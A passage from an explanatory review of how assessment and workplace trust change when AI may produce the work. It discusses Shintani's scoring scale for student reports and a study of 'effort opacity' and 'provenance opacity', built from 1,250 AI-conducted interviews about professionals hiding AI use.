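In one of Shintani's examples, a student submits a chatbot's report unchanged. It scores 1, because a teacher can treat it as evidence of the student's understanding only by taking the chatbot's text at face value. Adding an oral defence raises the score to 3, although the report may depend on AI just as much as before. Shintani explains that the teacher now assesses the report and the defence together. The student's work still fails the overall standard, partly because it includes too little about its limits. The video that STOC 2027 requires from authors adds evidence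 similar to that of an oral defence.

The scale would not reliably detect when a result was selected from several runs. The winning program from the 20 runs could score 4 for residual opacity, since anyone could read and run it without the system that wrote it. The required record covers what people accepted or rejected, but it doesn't explicitly cover runs that a system discarded by itself. A separate score for how well others can reconstruct the work has no minimum. Shintani assigned all the example scores and describes the thresholds as provisional, so we don't yet know whether other people would give the same scores.

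### Reports at work

Colleagues also treat documents as evidence about the people who send them. A careful report suggests that its author spent time on it and could answer questions. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, examine what happens to these inferences when AI may have written the report. They use "effort opacity" for the loss of the link between a piece of work and the human engagement behind it. One form of it is "provenance opacity", in which workers can't reconstruct the reasoning behind a document they have put their name to. (This is narrower than provenance in the sense of a record of origin.)

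The analysis covered 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Provenance opacity came up, at least as a possibility, in 45.1% of the interviews and in 75.2% of those with scientists. Uncertainty about how much work had gone into something came up in 38.1%.

Scientists who discussed provenance mostly described trying to protect it, for example by checking citations. But in cases across all professions that concerned how much work a person had done, 82.4% involved hiding it or letting AI obscure it, and only 5.5% involved avoiding this. One worker had AI design a database, and colleagues now come to that person for expertise on the subject. Another edits AI-written reports and sometimes adds a grammatical mistake so that colleagues will see that a human worked on them.

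These are people's own accounts, and a language model did most of the coding. Its provenance codes agreed only weakly with those of two human coders, who tended to find the problem more often, so the 45.1% is approximate. The difference between how people treated effort and how they treated authorship is better supported, because it also appeared in both human coders' smaller samples.

Van Nuenen and colleagues conclude that general rules about disclosing AI use miss much of what people conceal. They want employers to specify which parts of a job a person must do and who may check. One software developer finished a task in 16 minutes, let the employer think it had taken all day, and took a long weekend. If the developer had disclosed only that AI helped with the code, the employer still would not have known how quickly the task was done.
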